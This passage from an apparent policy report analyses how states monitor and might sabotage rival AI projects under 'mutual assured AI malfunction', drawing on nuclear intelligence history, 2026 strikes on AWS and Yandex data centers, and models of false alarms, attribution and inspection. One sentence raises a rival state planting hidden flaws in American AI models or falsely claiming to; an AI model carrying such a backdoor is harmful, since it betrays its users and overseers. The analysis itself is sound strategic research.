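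Washington could try to compensate by broadening its threat to any large Chinese data center, but Beijing would reasonably doubt that the United States would attack sites that mostly serve customers. Washington could also act on guesses, which would produce false alarms, or stay passive and rely on its lead.

The United States can tolerate staying passive while China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and its best open models trail by several months. Passivity becomes much riskier if China's threats work and American developers slow down. Chinese developers could then close a gap of four to seven months in well under a year, and Washington would need to know whether they had slowed down too. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would also accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown. The United States would then be relying on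 a promise it would struggle to check.

China's better view of American projects can also have a calming effect. A Chinese intelligence service that reads American developers' messages can discover that a frightening rumor is false, and a government that knows its rival is not close to a breakthrough has no reason to attack. American officials are less able to disprove a false rumor about a secret Chinese project.

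### Spying that looks like theft or sabotage

Engineers who find an intruder in a developer's network can often work out what the intruder could reach. They usually can't tell whether the intruder came to measure progress, steal methods or prepare to wreck a training run, because the early steps are much the same. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* points out that governments have strong incentives both to acquire AI that can automate research and to keep it from their rivals.

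Hackers' choice of target sometimes indicates whether they intend to spy or to sabotage. In February 2024, American agencies concluded that Chinese hackers inside US water, energy and transport networks were preparing to disrupt them, partly because those networks held little worth spying on. The same reasoning doesn't work for an AI developer, which has both secrets worth stealing and equipment worth disabling.

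Hardware raises the same problem. Gladstone's investigators found that American data centers depend on Chinese factories for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise. They also heard of an attack on one component that, if successful, would have shut down a data center for months. Feith cites a 2024 commercial dispute in which a Chinese maker of inverters, which convert electric current, remotely disabled its customers' equipment abroad. A component that reported a site's power use to a foreign government would be a good monitor, much like the meter that Kimpson and his colleagues need to recognize training runs. But if the same connection could switch the component off, the site's owner would have to treat it as a means of sabotage.

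Hendrycks and Khoja expect the agencies to prepare disruption as routinely as they spy, so a developer that discovers a foreign spy would often be right to assume that someone is also planning sabotage.

Distillation combines monitoring and theft. A Chinese developer that sends an American model a very large number of questions learns how good the model is and copies some of its abilities. Feith says that in April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of doing this through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in September three American agencies called such methods "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". It would be hard to persuade the agencies that any of this was monitoring for the sake of stability.

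### Security that also blinds rivals

For those who favor MAIM, Delaney lists the option of keeping developers below security level 5. Weaker security would let rivals keep watching and make cyberattacks more effective, which reduces the temptation to use missiles. It may also calm the rivalry, because if China could still steal American models late in a recursion, the American lead might never grow large enough to justify an attack. Delaney adds, however, that China might have too little compute to compete even with the same models.

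The case against leaving security weak is that theft could decide the race. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) describes the leading American developers as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and warns that China might reach advanced AI first through espionage or sabotage. A flaw left open for Chinese intelligence is also open to Russia, criminal gangs and anyone else who finds it. For dangerous models, this is a stronger argument than any in favor of weak security.

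Protecting model weights from theft conflicts only partly with letting rivals see a developer's progress, because the two can be handled separately. A developer could guard its weights at security level 5 while publishing its internal test scores and the share of its compute that goes to research. But rivals would have to believe the published figures, and level 5 security would keep out the spies who could check them.

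Companies are unlikely to keep their security weak so that Beijing can watch them, and some plans would tighten it as AI research nears full automation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists a developer approaching that point as a primary use case. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it expected to need protection against theft by state-level adversaries, especially in a "dramatic acceleration", and has since told investors that it has met its own threshold for faster progress. If developers follow these plans, rivals will lose much of their ability to see what developers are doing just before a recursion, and they may take the new security as a sign that one is about to start.

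### False information

Arnold expects states that fear sabotage to understate their progress, and adds in AI Frontiers that advanced AI could help them do so. Holding back their best models would be simpler. If Zhipu had finished GLM-5.2 six months before releasing it, a measured lag of four to seven months behind public American models would mean that Zhipu had actually been between two months ahead of those models and one month behind them. American developers also hold models back, so they could still have been ahead. Tests of open models show the minimum that Chinese developers can do, but their unreleased models may be more capable.

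The same doubt applies to statements of intent. China says it is focusing on practical uses of AI, which fits its spending and its shortage of chips, but a government with a secret project would say the same thing.

Evidence from inside a project is harder to forge, because a false test report has to agree with staff messages, accounts from human sources and the number of chips the project is using. An intelligence service with several independent sources can compare them. With fewer sources inside China, the United States would be easier to fool, so deception would widen the existing imbalance.

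Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden flaws into American models, or falsely claim that it had, and that either could make the United States afraid to use its own AI for military purposes. Making the claim would take almost no effort, while checking a large model for hidden flaws would take time that American developers would rather spend on research.

### Russia as a third watcher

Most of the literature considers only the United States and China, but Russia may be the country most tempted to use sabotage. Delaney points out that Russia cannot compete in AI as China can, so it has more reason to stop everyone else. It also has few large AI projects of its own to lose, so Washington and Beijing could not deter it by threatening to sabotage them in return.

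Russia has good spies. In January 2024 Microsoft, then OpenAI's main supplier of compute, disclosed that hackers working for Russian foreign intelligence had read its senior executives' emails. Gladstone's investigators think powers other than China have probably penetrated American developers too. Russia also has a market for stolen secrets. According to King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the United States sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker, in February 2026 over trade secrets stolen from an American company. The case did not concern an AI developer, but such a broker could also buy AI secrets.

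A third state spying on AI projects weakens the proponents' argument that sabotage deters even without attribution. If only two states were involved, the victim could at least guess correctly who was responsible. If Russia secretly damaged an American data center, Washington would probably suspect China first and might retaliate against it. Russia could also pass Beijing a real or forged report that an American developer was close to superintelligence. China's own spies might be able to expose a forgery. Washington would find a similar report about a Chinese project much harder to check.

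## How well states have seen rivals' secret weapons programs

Governments have tried to track each other's secret weapons programs since the 1940s, and their record is better than the famous failures suggest. They have been best at finding distinctive buildings, and worst at judging what went on inside ordinary buildings and what other governments intended.

### How often the estimates were right

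The researcher Alex Bollfrass compared what American, British and German agencies believed about foreign nuclear programs during the Cold War. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European services were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. If 10% of a service's estimates were wrong and the errors split in that proportion, about 9% of all its estimates would be too low and 1% too high.

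This is somewhat reassuring for proponents of MAIM, because false alarms are the errors most likely to cause an unnecessary attack. But a threat of sabotage cannot stop a project that nobody has noticed. Estimates were also less accurate for larger and more complex programs, a weakness that matters for AI and that the average does not show. *Misunderestimation* (2006) describes a more uneven record for the United States, which overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'.

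Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons after promising under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to. None of them got a bomb while it was a member, though North Korea left and then built one. International inspectors missed secret sites in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, but in each case somebody discovered the program, or the government gave it up, before it produced a weapon. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty and dismantled them before disclosing them in 1993.

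The table gives nine of the best-known cases.

| Program | What intelligence services believed | What proved true | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Most probable date 1953 | First test on August 29, 1949 | Late |
| Soviet long-range missiles, 1960–61 | 140 to 200 ready by mid-1961 | About four | False alarm |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Deployment unlikely | Photographs showed launch sites on October 14 | In time |
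| Soviet biological weapons, 1973–92 | Suspicions, but little idea of the scale | Tens of thousands of staff | Missed for about 16 years |
| Iraq's nuclear program, 1980s | Probably many years from a bomb | Secret enrichment at sites nobody was watching | Missed |
| India's nuclear tests, 1998 | No test soon | Five tests, on May 11 and 13 | Missed |
| Iraq's banned weapons, 2002–03 | Chemical and biological stocks, and a revived nuclear program | No stocks, and no nuclear program since 1991 | False alarm |
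| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Unexplained building | Nearly finished reactor | In time |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment site, 2009 | Secret enrichment plant | The same, not yet running | In time |

### What separated the successes from the failures

In all three cases marked "in time", the watching government had pictures or plans of something whose purpose experts could recognize. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) similarly states that existing weapons storage bunkers are so distinctive that satellites identify them easily, and that the main problem with undeclared stocks is knowing where to look.

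Before satellites existed, a weapons program's size alone did not make it much easier to detect. The Soviet Union began building Arzamas-16, its counterpart to Los Alamos, in 1946. According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence first detected it through intercepted communications, and a U-2 spy plane did not photograph it until February 1960, after the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs.

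Nuclear work also uses rare materials that leave traces. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris five days after the first Soviet test. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2009) documents how several agencies worked together to identify the debris. President Truman announced the test on September 23. The debris was excellent evidence of a Soviet bomb, but it came only after the bomb existed. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, before the test Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, and Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave them 20 years.

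Groves had done much better against Germany. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Vince Houghton's explanation is that Groves controlled the whole intelligence effort against the German program, while nobody had that control over the effort against the Soviet one. That may be part of the reason, but Allied armies also overran the German laboratories and could not do the same in Russia.

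The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest precedent for a secret AI project. Its institutes looked like ordinary medical research and drug production sites and used much of the same equipment. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. Washington suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. Outsiders learned the program's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

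Defectors can also be wrong or lying. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and American officials made it part of the public case for the 2003 invasion. He convinced them partly because he told them what they already expected. Inspectors had found after the 1991 war that Iraq was much closer to a bomb than analysts had thought, and they were determined not to miss a weapons program again. They came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments.

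Analysts assessing Soviet forces had also leaned toward the worst plausible case. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA collection about the agency's work on the Soviet Union, explains that they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead the country to buy more defense than necessary. That was roughly true of the supposed missile gap, which cost money and frightened voters until spy planes and then satellites showed that it didn't exist. The same reasoning would fail under MAIM, because an overestimate could lead to an attack.

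American analysts made the opposite mistake about India and failed to foresee its 1998 nuclear tests. The party that won that year's election had promised to make India a nuclear power, but analysts expected it to behave cautiously in office. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, blamed this assumption and a shortage of human sources. India had also hidden its preparations better than in 1995, when the American ambassador confronted Indian officials with satellite evidence that they were preparing a test. India held off then, but its scientists learned what the satellites could see.

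A state that used MAIM's milder steps to warn a rival would run the same risk. A warning has to refer to something the rival has done, and the rival can then work out how the state knew.

Identifying a facility did not always settle its purpose either. In 2007 Israel gave Washington photographs taken inside a building in the Syrian desert, which showed a reactor of North Korean design. American agencies were highly confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. President Bush decided against bombing the reactor, but Israeli jets destroyed it on September 6. The two allies had much the same evidence and made opposite decisions, so a rival could not have predicted from the evidence alone whether it would be attacked.

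### What the saboteurs of Osirak and Natanz learned

Hendrycks and Khoja cite Iran as a precedent, and its history gives them some support. Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz became public in 2002, and more than two decades later Iran had not tested a bomb. But attacks on nuclear programs have also made those programs harder to see.

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources that became available after 2003, concluded that the raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. The raid had removed the part of Iraq's nuclear program that outsiders could watch, and the new program had no single building to bomb. The American-led air campaign began in January 1991 with two nuclear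 sites on its target list, but inspectors found more than 20 after the war.

Around the beginning of 2010, the Stuxnet worm damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, the 11% that MIRI cites. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Outside estimates of the delay to Iran's program range from almost nothing to about two years.

Those estimates were possible only because international inspectors regularly visited Natanz and reported how many machines were in place. An attacker who sabotaged a rival's training run would have no inspectors to report the damage. When American forces struck Fordow, Natanz and a third site in June 2025, they knew exactly where the buildings were, but Iran's highly enriched uranium could be moved. Inspectors lost access after the strikes and could no longer verify where about 440 kg of it was.

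### Why Washington and Moscow left each other's satellites alone

The Soviet Union at first condemned spy satellites as illegal, but dropped the objection in the early 1960s, after it had launched its own. When it negotiated missile limits with the United States, it refused inspections because it feared espionage, as Baker recounts, so satellites became the only agreed way to check compliance. In 1972 each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", meaning satellites and other remote sensors, and not to obstruct them through deliberate concealment.

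*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) traces such clauses through to New START, which expired in February 2026. The two governments also argued over the details. In the 1970s the Soviets complained about shelters the Americans had put over missile silos during construction, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

The arrangement lasted because it protected a kind of surveillance that revealed few other secrets. A photograph of a silo showed that a missile was there, which both sides wanted the other to know, but did not help anyone copy the missile. A similar promise about AI could cover satellite images of data centers, and states could agree not to hide cooling equipment or put it underground. It would not protect the most important sources, the spies in laboratories and hackers in company networks who could reveal an intelligence recursion, and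 no government has promised to tolerate them.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

States have now attacked data centers in two wars. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon.

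*Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) says Iran's Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because of American military work there. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but has not said whether the strikes affected its operations. Iran could find the building, but outsiders still don't know whether it was running the work Iran wanted to stop. By September, Amazon had concluded that it could not recover data held only at two of the sites, but said most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies.

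In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. The sites held all three of the company's supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models. Finding them took little espionage, because Yandex's own website gave the machines' locations, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* links to it. Otherwise, the Sasovo site, which held two of the machines, might have passed for something else, since it is inside a machine-tool factory, as The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site* (2026) reports.

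It was much harder to learn what the strikes had achieved. 24 Канал's *Пошкоджено третину будівлі* (2026) reported that satellite images from October 12 showed damage to a third of the Sasovo building. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) quoted four computing specialists who said they were convinced that fire and smoke had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. They thought cleaning might take months and replacing the Nvidia chips might take years.

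On October 26, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). Yandex has an obvious reason to play down the damage, and the specialists were reasoning from the outside, so neither account is conclusive. Even by Yandex's account, the machines were still offline, but an attacker who wanted to destroy them would first have had to find them again.

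Yandex says it moved its computers out of the data center within 18 days of the first strike, although the Council on Foreign Relations argues that data centers are vulnerable partly because they cannot move when threatened, as bombers can. Yandex's three machines had about 3,800 chips when it announced them in 2021, or about 470 servers at eight chips each. A cluster of 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers and need a new site with well over 100 megawatts of power. A large project would therefore find it much harder to move after a first attack, while a small one might manage it in weeks.

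Both attacks took place in wars already under way, so they are weak evidence of whether a government would strike a rival's data center in peacetime. They also show that the side effects are large. The strikes on Yandex disrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia, though stopping AI research was not their stated purpose.

### What carries over to AI

Large data centers, like reactors and enrichment plants, are fixed, expensive and slow to build. States should be able to find most of them, as they found Fordow. The comparison is weaker for what the buildings contain. Inspectors treat 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, and almost nobody has an innocent reason to hold that much in secret. AI chips are ordinary commercial goods. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. It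 estimates that they could trace all but about a million of the rest, and a million chips is enough for ten clusters of 100,000. That million is an upper limit on what someone could hide, but uranium inspectors would not accept a comparable gap.

Scher considers AI research harder to detect than earlier weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a noticeable physical footprint. He cites work on the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those advances with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. A state couldn't find every group of eight chips in the world. Turning many such advances into a frontier model takes far more compute, so a rival would have a better chance of detecting that stage.

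AI also has no counterpart to the debris that aircraft can collect after a nuclear test. If a developer kept its best model private, rivals would have no such evidence of what the model could do.

Several of the patterns Bollfrass found in the nuclear record are also unfavorable. Analysts did worse on large programs, on countries with civilian nuclear power and on programs that relied on imports, even though imports ought to be easier to track. China's AI industry is similarly large, mostly civilian and dependent on foreign chips. Analysts did better where inspectors visited civilian sites, but no country accepts such visits to its AI data centers. Leaders' own statements usually helped too, which gives China some advantage as long as American developers keep announcing their plans to automate research.

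The remaining source is insiders. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a secret project would need to recruit from a group small enough for an intelligence service to follow. Any recruit could defect and expose the project, as Pasechnik did when he finally exposed the Soviet biological program. But as AIs take over the research, a project needs fewer people, and an intelligence recursion in the strict sense needs almost none for the research itself. Rivals would then have fewer potential informants when they most needed them.

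Even nuclear weapons programs may become harder to detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) judges that monitoring was fairly good at catching violations from the late Cold War into the 1990s, but warns that newer technologies, including AI, are shrinking the footprint a weapons program leaves.

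## How false alarms and missed warnings affect deterrence

Under a threat of sabotage, intelligence errors affect both the government deciding whether to race and the government deciding whether to attack. A small model shows how. Its numbers are illustrative, so the direction of a change in the results matters more than its size.

### The state deciding whether to race

Suppose a government would gain G by racing to superintelligence and would lose S if its rival sabotaged it. The rival sabotages it with probability d if it races. Because spies sometimes raise false alarms, the rival also sabotages it with probability f if it does not race. Racing is worth G − d × S and holding back is worth −f × S, so the government holds back if

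(d − f) × S ≥ G

With S = 100 and G = 30, d must exceed f by at least 0.3.

| Rival's intelligence | d | f | (d − f) × S | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 0.60 | 0.20 | 40 | Holds back |
| More false alarms | 0.60 | 0.35 | 25 | Races |
| More missed warnings | 0.45 | 0.20 | 25 | Races |

Raising the false-alarm rate f by 0.15 weakens deterrence exactly as much as lowering the detection rate d by 0.15. As with vague red lines, the threat deters only if holding back lowers the risk of being attacked, so a rival that attacks on slight suspicion may frighten a state without deterring it.

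The two errors are equally harmful only because S is the same in both cases. A racing state probably has more to lose than a harmless one. If it lost 150 while a harmless state still lost 100, the threat would deter even at f = 0.35, because 0.6 × 150 − 0.35 × 100 = 55.

Both d and f are the racing government's beliefs. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a government unsure how much its rivals can see may overestimate d. But it may also overestimate f, especially after an attack on a harmless site, and that would cancel some of the deterrence gained from overestimating d.

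### The state deciding whether to attack

Suppose a government monitoring a rival starts each year believing there is a 5% chance that the rival is racing. Its sources raise an alarm in 80% of the years when the rival is racing and in 10% of the years when it is not. Over 1,000 such years, they would raise 40 true alarms in the 50 years of racing and 95 false alarms in the other 950. Since 40 of the 135 alarms would be true, one alarm raises the government's belief that its rival is racing to about 30%.

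If an independent source of the same quality also raises an alarm, the belief rises from about 30% to about 77%. Two analysts who read the same chip count are not independent, so the second's agreement would leave the belief close to 30%.

Whether 30% is enough depends on the stakes. Let C be the cost of attacking, including any retaliation, q the chance that the attack succeeds, and L the loss it would prevent. Attacking pays if

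belief > C ÷ (q × L)

With C = 20, q = 0.5 and L = 100, the bar is 40%, so the government waits for a second alarm. If its leaders come to expect a loss of 200 from a rival's success, the bar drops to 20% and one alarm is enough, even though the evidence is no better.

A government that attacks after a single alarm has a 10% chance each year of attacking a rival that is not racing. Over ten years, the chance of at least one unwarranted attack is

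1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

It is 41% over five years and 88% over twenty. This fits Sarah Kreps's argument, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that the main danger lies in a long ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. A shorter period gives spies fewer chances to be wrong, but it also leaves less time to respond. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that haste is dangerous because developers cut corners on safety.

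A government with two independent sources can choose how much evidence to require. The table assumes that half of all attacks fail, so d and f are half the chances of attack.

| Rule | Chance of attacking a racer | Chance of attacking a harmless rival | (d − f) × S | Chance of an unwarranted attack in ten harmless years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack if either source raises an alarm | 96% | 19% | 38.5 | 88% |
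| Attack only if both do | 64% | 1% | 31.5 | 10% |

Both rules deter a rival with G = 30, but the strict one causes far fewer unwarranted attacks. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives the general reason for preferring it. An excessive threat would do no harm if it always worked and was never carried out by accident, but a dog that bites trespassers may also bite people who are not trespassing. If the risk of accident grows with the threat, the best threat is the smallest one that still works. However, the strict rule leaves a margin of only 1.5, and the second alarm may come too late.

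### Why successful deterrence makes most alarms false

If the threat works, the 5% starting belief must fall. Suppose the rival is deterred well enough that it races in only 1% of years. In 1,000 years, the sources then catch 8 real races and raise 99 false alarms, so only about 7% of alarms are correct. Even a frightened government with a 20% threshold for attacking should not attack on that evidence. But a rival that understands this has less to fear, and may start racing again.

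The two sides can settle between these extremes. With a 20% bar, the rival races in about 3% of years, because one alarm then raises the watching government's estimate that the rival is racing to exactly 20%. The government attacks after about six alarms in seven, just often enough to make racing unattractive, and 80% of alarms are false. With a 40% bar, the rival races in nearly 8% of years and 60% of alarms are false. A lower bar therefore leads the rival to race less often, but a larger share of attacks hit a rival that isn't racing.

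Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reached a similar result for preventive war in general. In their model, one state can invest in arms that would shift the balance of power, and its adversary can attack before the arms are ready. When the adversary can see the decision to invest, the threat of war deters the first state from arming and peace holds. When the adversary cannot see it, the first state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the shift as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the adversary may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against countries that are not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

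The illustrative model behaves the same way. If better methods of sabotage raised q from 0.5 to 0.9 while L stayed at 100, the threshold for sabotage would fall from 40% to 22%, and a single alarm would be enough to meet it. More reliable sabotage, which proponents of MAIM usually treat as an improvement, strengthens the threat but also makes leaders willing to act on weaker evidence.

Debs and Monteiro's theory is the closest of the general theories to MAIM, and it partly supports both sides. It predicts peace when arming is visible, as MAIM's proponents hope, but also attacks on states that are not arming when arming is hard to see, as critics fear. However, the theory assumes that a government chooses whether to arm. Much of the growth in AI comes from companies investing for profit, which no single official decided on and no official can easily cancel. In that respect it resembles ordinary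 economic growth, and scholars have traditionally thought that large, rapid shifts in power caused by economic growth are enough to cause preventive war. Sabotage may also only delay a project, so the attacker could face the same decision again a few months later.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that preventive war still happens, but less often than most models predict, when states have to use past and present capabilities to estimate how power will shift. Most models assume that states know this in advance. But an intelligence recursion in AI would be unlike anything that came before, so a government that forecasts from past experience would probably react too late.

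Uncertainty about the stakes can raise the bar too. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists three things that America's adversaries may doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to threaten their survival. Suppose Beijing puts each at 60% and would value the full disaster at 1,000. Then

L = 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 216

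and the bar is about 19%, so one alarm is enough. If American commitments cut the last probability to 30%, L falls to 108 and the bar rises to 37%, above what one alarm can justify. The hard part is making the commitments believable. A country with overwhelming power might lose little by breaking a promise, and the leaders who made it may no longer be in office.

### When both sides are watching

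Under MAIM, each government watches the other and knows the other is watching. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a fight neither wants. He pictured an armed householder facing an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

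In Schelling's first version, peace is worth 1 to each player, attacking alone is worth h, and suffering an attack without attacking is worth −h. If both attack, each gets 0. Each player also has a known probability P of attacking when he shouldn't, through irrationality or accident. He should hold back as long as the other's

P < 1 − h

If attacking alone is worth 0.5 (h = 0.5), the limit on each side's chance of irrational attack (P) is 50%. If both have P = 0.2, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. Schelling expected each side's fear to increase the other's, but found that it did not. If both sides are below the limit, the risk of attack stays where it was, and if either is above it, both attack. The limit falls as the value of attacking alone rises. If that value were 0.9, a 10% chance of irrational attack would be enough to lead both sides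 to attack.

In Schelling's model, fear builds up when the players have imperfect warning systems, which may mistake a plane for a seagull or a seagull for a plane. A player who grows more afraid of attack demands less evidence before responding, so he is more likely to attack by mistake. The other player sees this and demands less evidence too. Suppose each government's yearly chance of attacking by mistake is 2% plus half of the other's chance. Both chances then settle at 4%. If the share is nine-tenths instead of half, they settle at 20%, and if it is the whole of the other's chance, they never settle.

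This theory fits missile attacks better than sabotage. Schelling's players gain from attacking first because a successful surprise attack wins the war. Wrecking a rival's data center does not protect a government's own, so fear of sabotage gives it little reason to sabotage first, unless it expects the dispute to escalate to violence. The loop between the two standards of evidence applies more easily to sabotage. A state that fears sabotage hides more of its work. Its rival then sees less, worries more and accepts weaker evidence, which gives the state another reason to hide.

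Schelling doubted that two sides could agree to react less quickly to alarms, because neither can check what standard the other will apply in a future emergency. He thought they might do better to visibly reduce their own ability to attack by surprise. The richer side might even pay to improve the other's warning system. By the same reasoning, a leading AI power could gain from giving its rival a clearer view of its projects.

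Schelling pointed out that two players have less reason to relax their alerts if they must also guard against somebody else. Unseen parties can also weaken the case for striking first. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) models an agent that wants to survive as long as possible and cannot know who else is nearby. In one example, it faces a known aggressor and can expect to last 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is guaranteed to remain better only if the agent sees at most a 44.5% chance that some unseen party will act. Dam's agents are much simpler than governments, but a government that sabotages its main rival also has to consider what other states might then do.

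### When nobody knows who attacked

Mueller observes that a missile strike on an AI project would be obvious, while the victim might never trace a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem with one defender and several possible attackers. The defender sees only a noisy signal, so it may perceive an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. An attacker strikes if the benefit exceeds the increase in its risk of retaliation. That increase is the same d − f that a state weighs when deciding whether to race.

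Their main finding is that attackers embolden one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender blames it for more of the attacks whose source is unclear. The others then run less risk, so they attack more too. American officials said Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses during the 2018 Winter Olympics to shift suspicion onto a country already notorious for hacking. Misattribution can also endanger a bystander. In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US military computers. The United States at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate.

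This applies more to the victim of sabotage than to a government watching for a race. Washington would know who owns a data center in Inner Mongolia, but it might well be unsure who had damaged one in Texas. Each act of sabotage by China would make sabotage safer for Russia, and a policy aimed at deterring only Beijing would not address that risk.

Baliga and colleagues also show that better intelligence can weaken deterrence. Reducing false alarms always helps, but detecting more attacks can backfire if the defender cannot tell who carried them out. The newly detected attacks then make it harder to attribute the ones the defender would have detected anyway.

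Being able to identify some attacks with certainty can also weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, an alarm follows 75% of attacks and 25% of quiet periods, and a lone attacker strikes a quarter of the time. The defender then learns to recognize code that only this attacker uses, which appears in a quarter of its attacks. An alarm without the code now seems more likely to be false, so the defender retaliates after a third of such alarms instead of two-thirds. The attacker then strikes a third of the time, up from a quarter.

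The same could happen with a well-placed spy. If Beijing knew that Washington had a source who would probably report a recursion, it could expect Washington to dismiss a surge in computing alone if the source reported nothing. This effect depends on the attacker knowing about the improvement. Baliga and colleagues note that a secret improvement can only help the defender, so the risk is greater for monitoring that both sides know about than for ordinary spying.

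In the model, giving the defender a more destructive means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it. A defender unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use the milder weapon where it would otherwise have used the harsher one. By this reasoning, including quiet cyber tools in the escalation ladder could make the threat of missile strikes less believable and the overall threat easier to bear. But the model leaves out the danger of escalation, which is the main reason for having mild options. It also assumes that a defender certain of the culprit would want to retaliate, which is doubtful when the culprit is a nuclear power.

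### What inspectors have that spies lack

Mathematicians who advise on arms control have studied a more orderly version of the problem of watching a rival. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks that another party is following legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. In *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the inspector has limited resources, and the other party may falsify the data. The methods apply to nuclear material accounting, where inspectors compare the recorded stock with what they can measure.

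If timing does not matter, *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that the overall chances of a false alarm and of a missed violation are all an inspector needs to choose the best test. For AI, timing matters a great deal. Avenhaus and Morton Canty studied inspections in which the violator's gain grows with the time before discovery. Suppose an inspector visits at the end of every year and can make one extra visit. If the extra visit always comes in the middle of the year, a violator can start just after either visit and have six months undisturbed. If the inspector picks the date at random in the best way, the violator can expect no more than

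1/e ≈ 0.37 of a year

or about 19 weeks. The slower state in the earlier timing example needed another 22 weeks to assess, decide and act, which makes 41. That would be in time to interrupt a recursion lasting a year, but not one lasting 22 weeks.

An inspector can also respond to an alarm by looking again. If that has a downside of 1, compared with 20 for an attack, the bar for responding falls from 40% to 2%, so the inspector can investigate every alarm. A government that relies on spies has no comparable option, since a second look may take months and expose a source. Inspectors also check compliance with a written rule at declared sites, whereas MAIM has no written rule or declared sites.

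The inspector can gain by announcing a strategy in advance and committing to it, which Avenhaus and his co-authors call leadership. Commitment would address the weakness that successful deterrence creates, because a committed government would still respond when it suspected a false alarm. Baliga and colleagues find that a committed defender retaliates more after some signals and deters every attacker better, though it may promise to retaliate less after the most ambiguous signals.

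A public inspectorate can publish its test and apply it routinely. To do the same, a government relying on espionage would have to reveal what its spies can see, as Washington did to India before the 1998 nuclear tests. It would also have to keep its promise to follow the test, even if that meant attacking a nuclear-armed state on evidence it believed was probably wrong.

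## Formal models and exercises of the US-China AI contest

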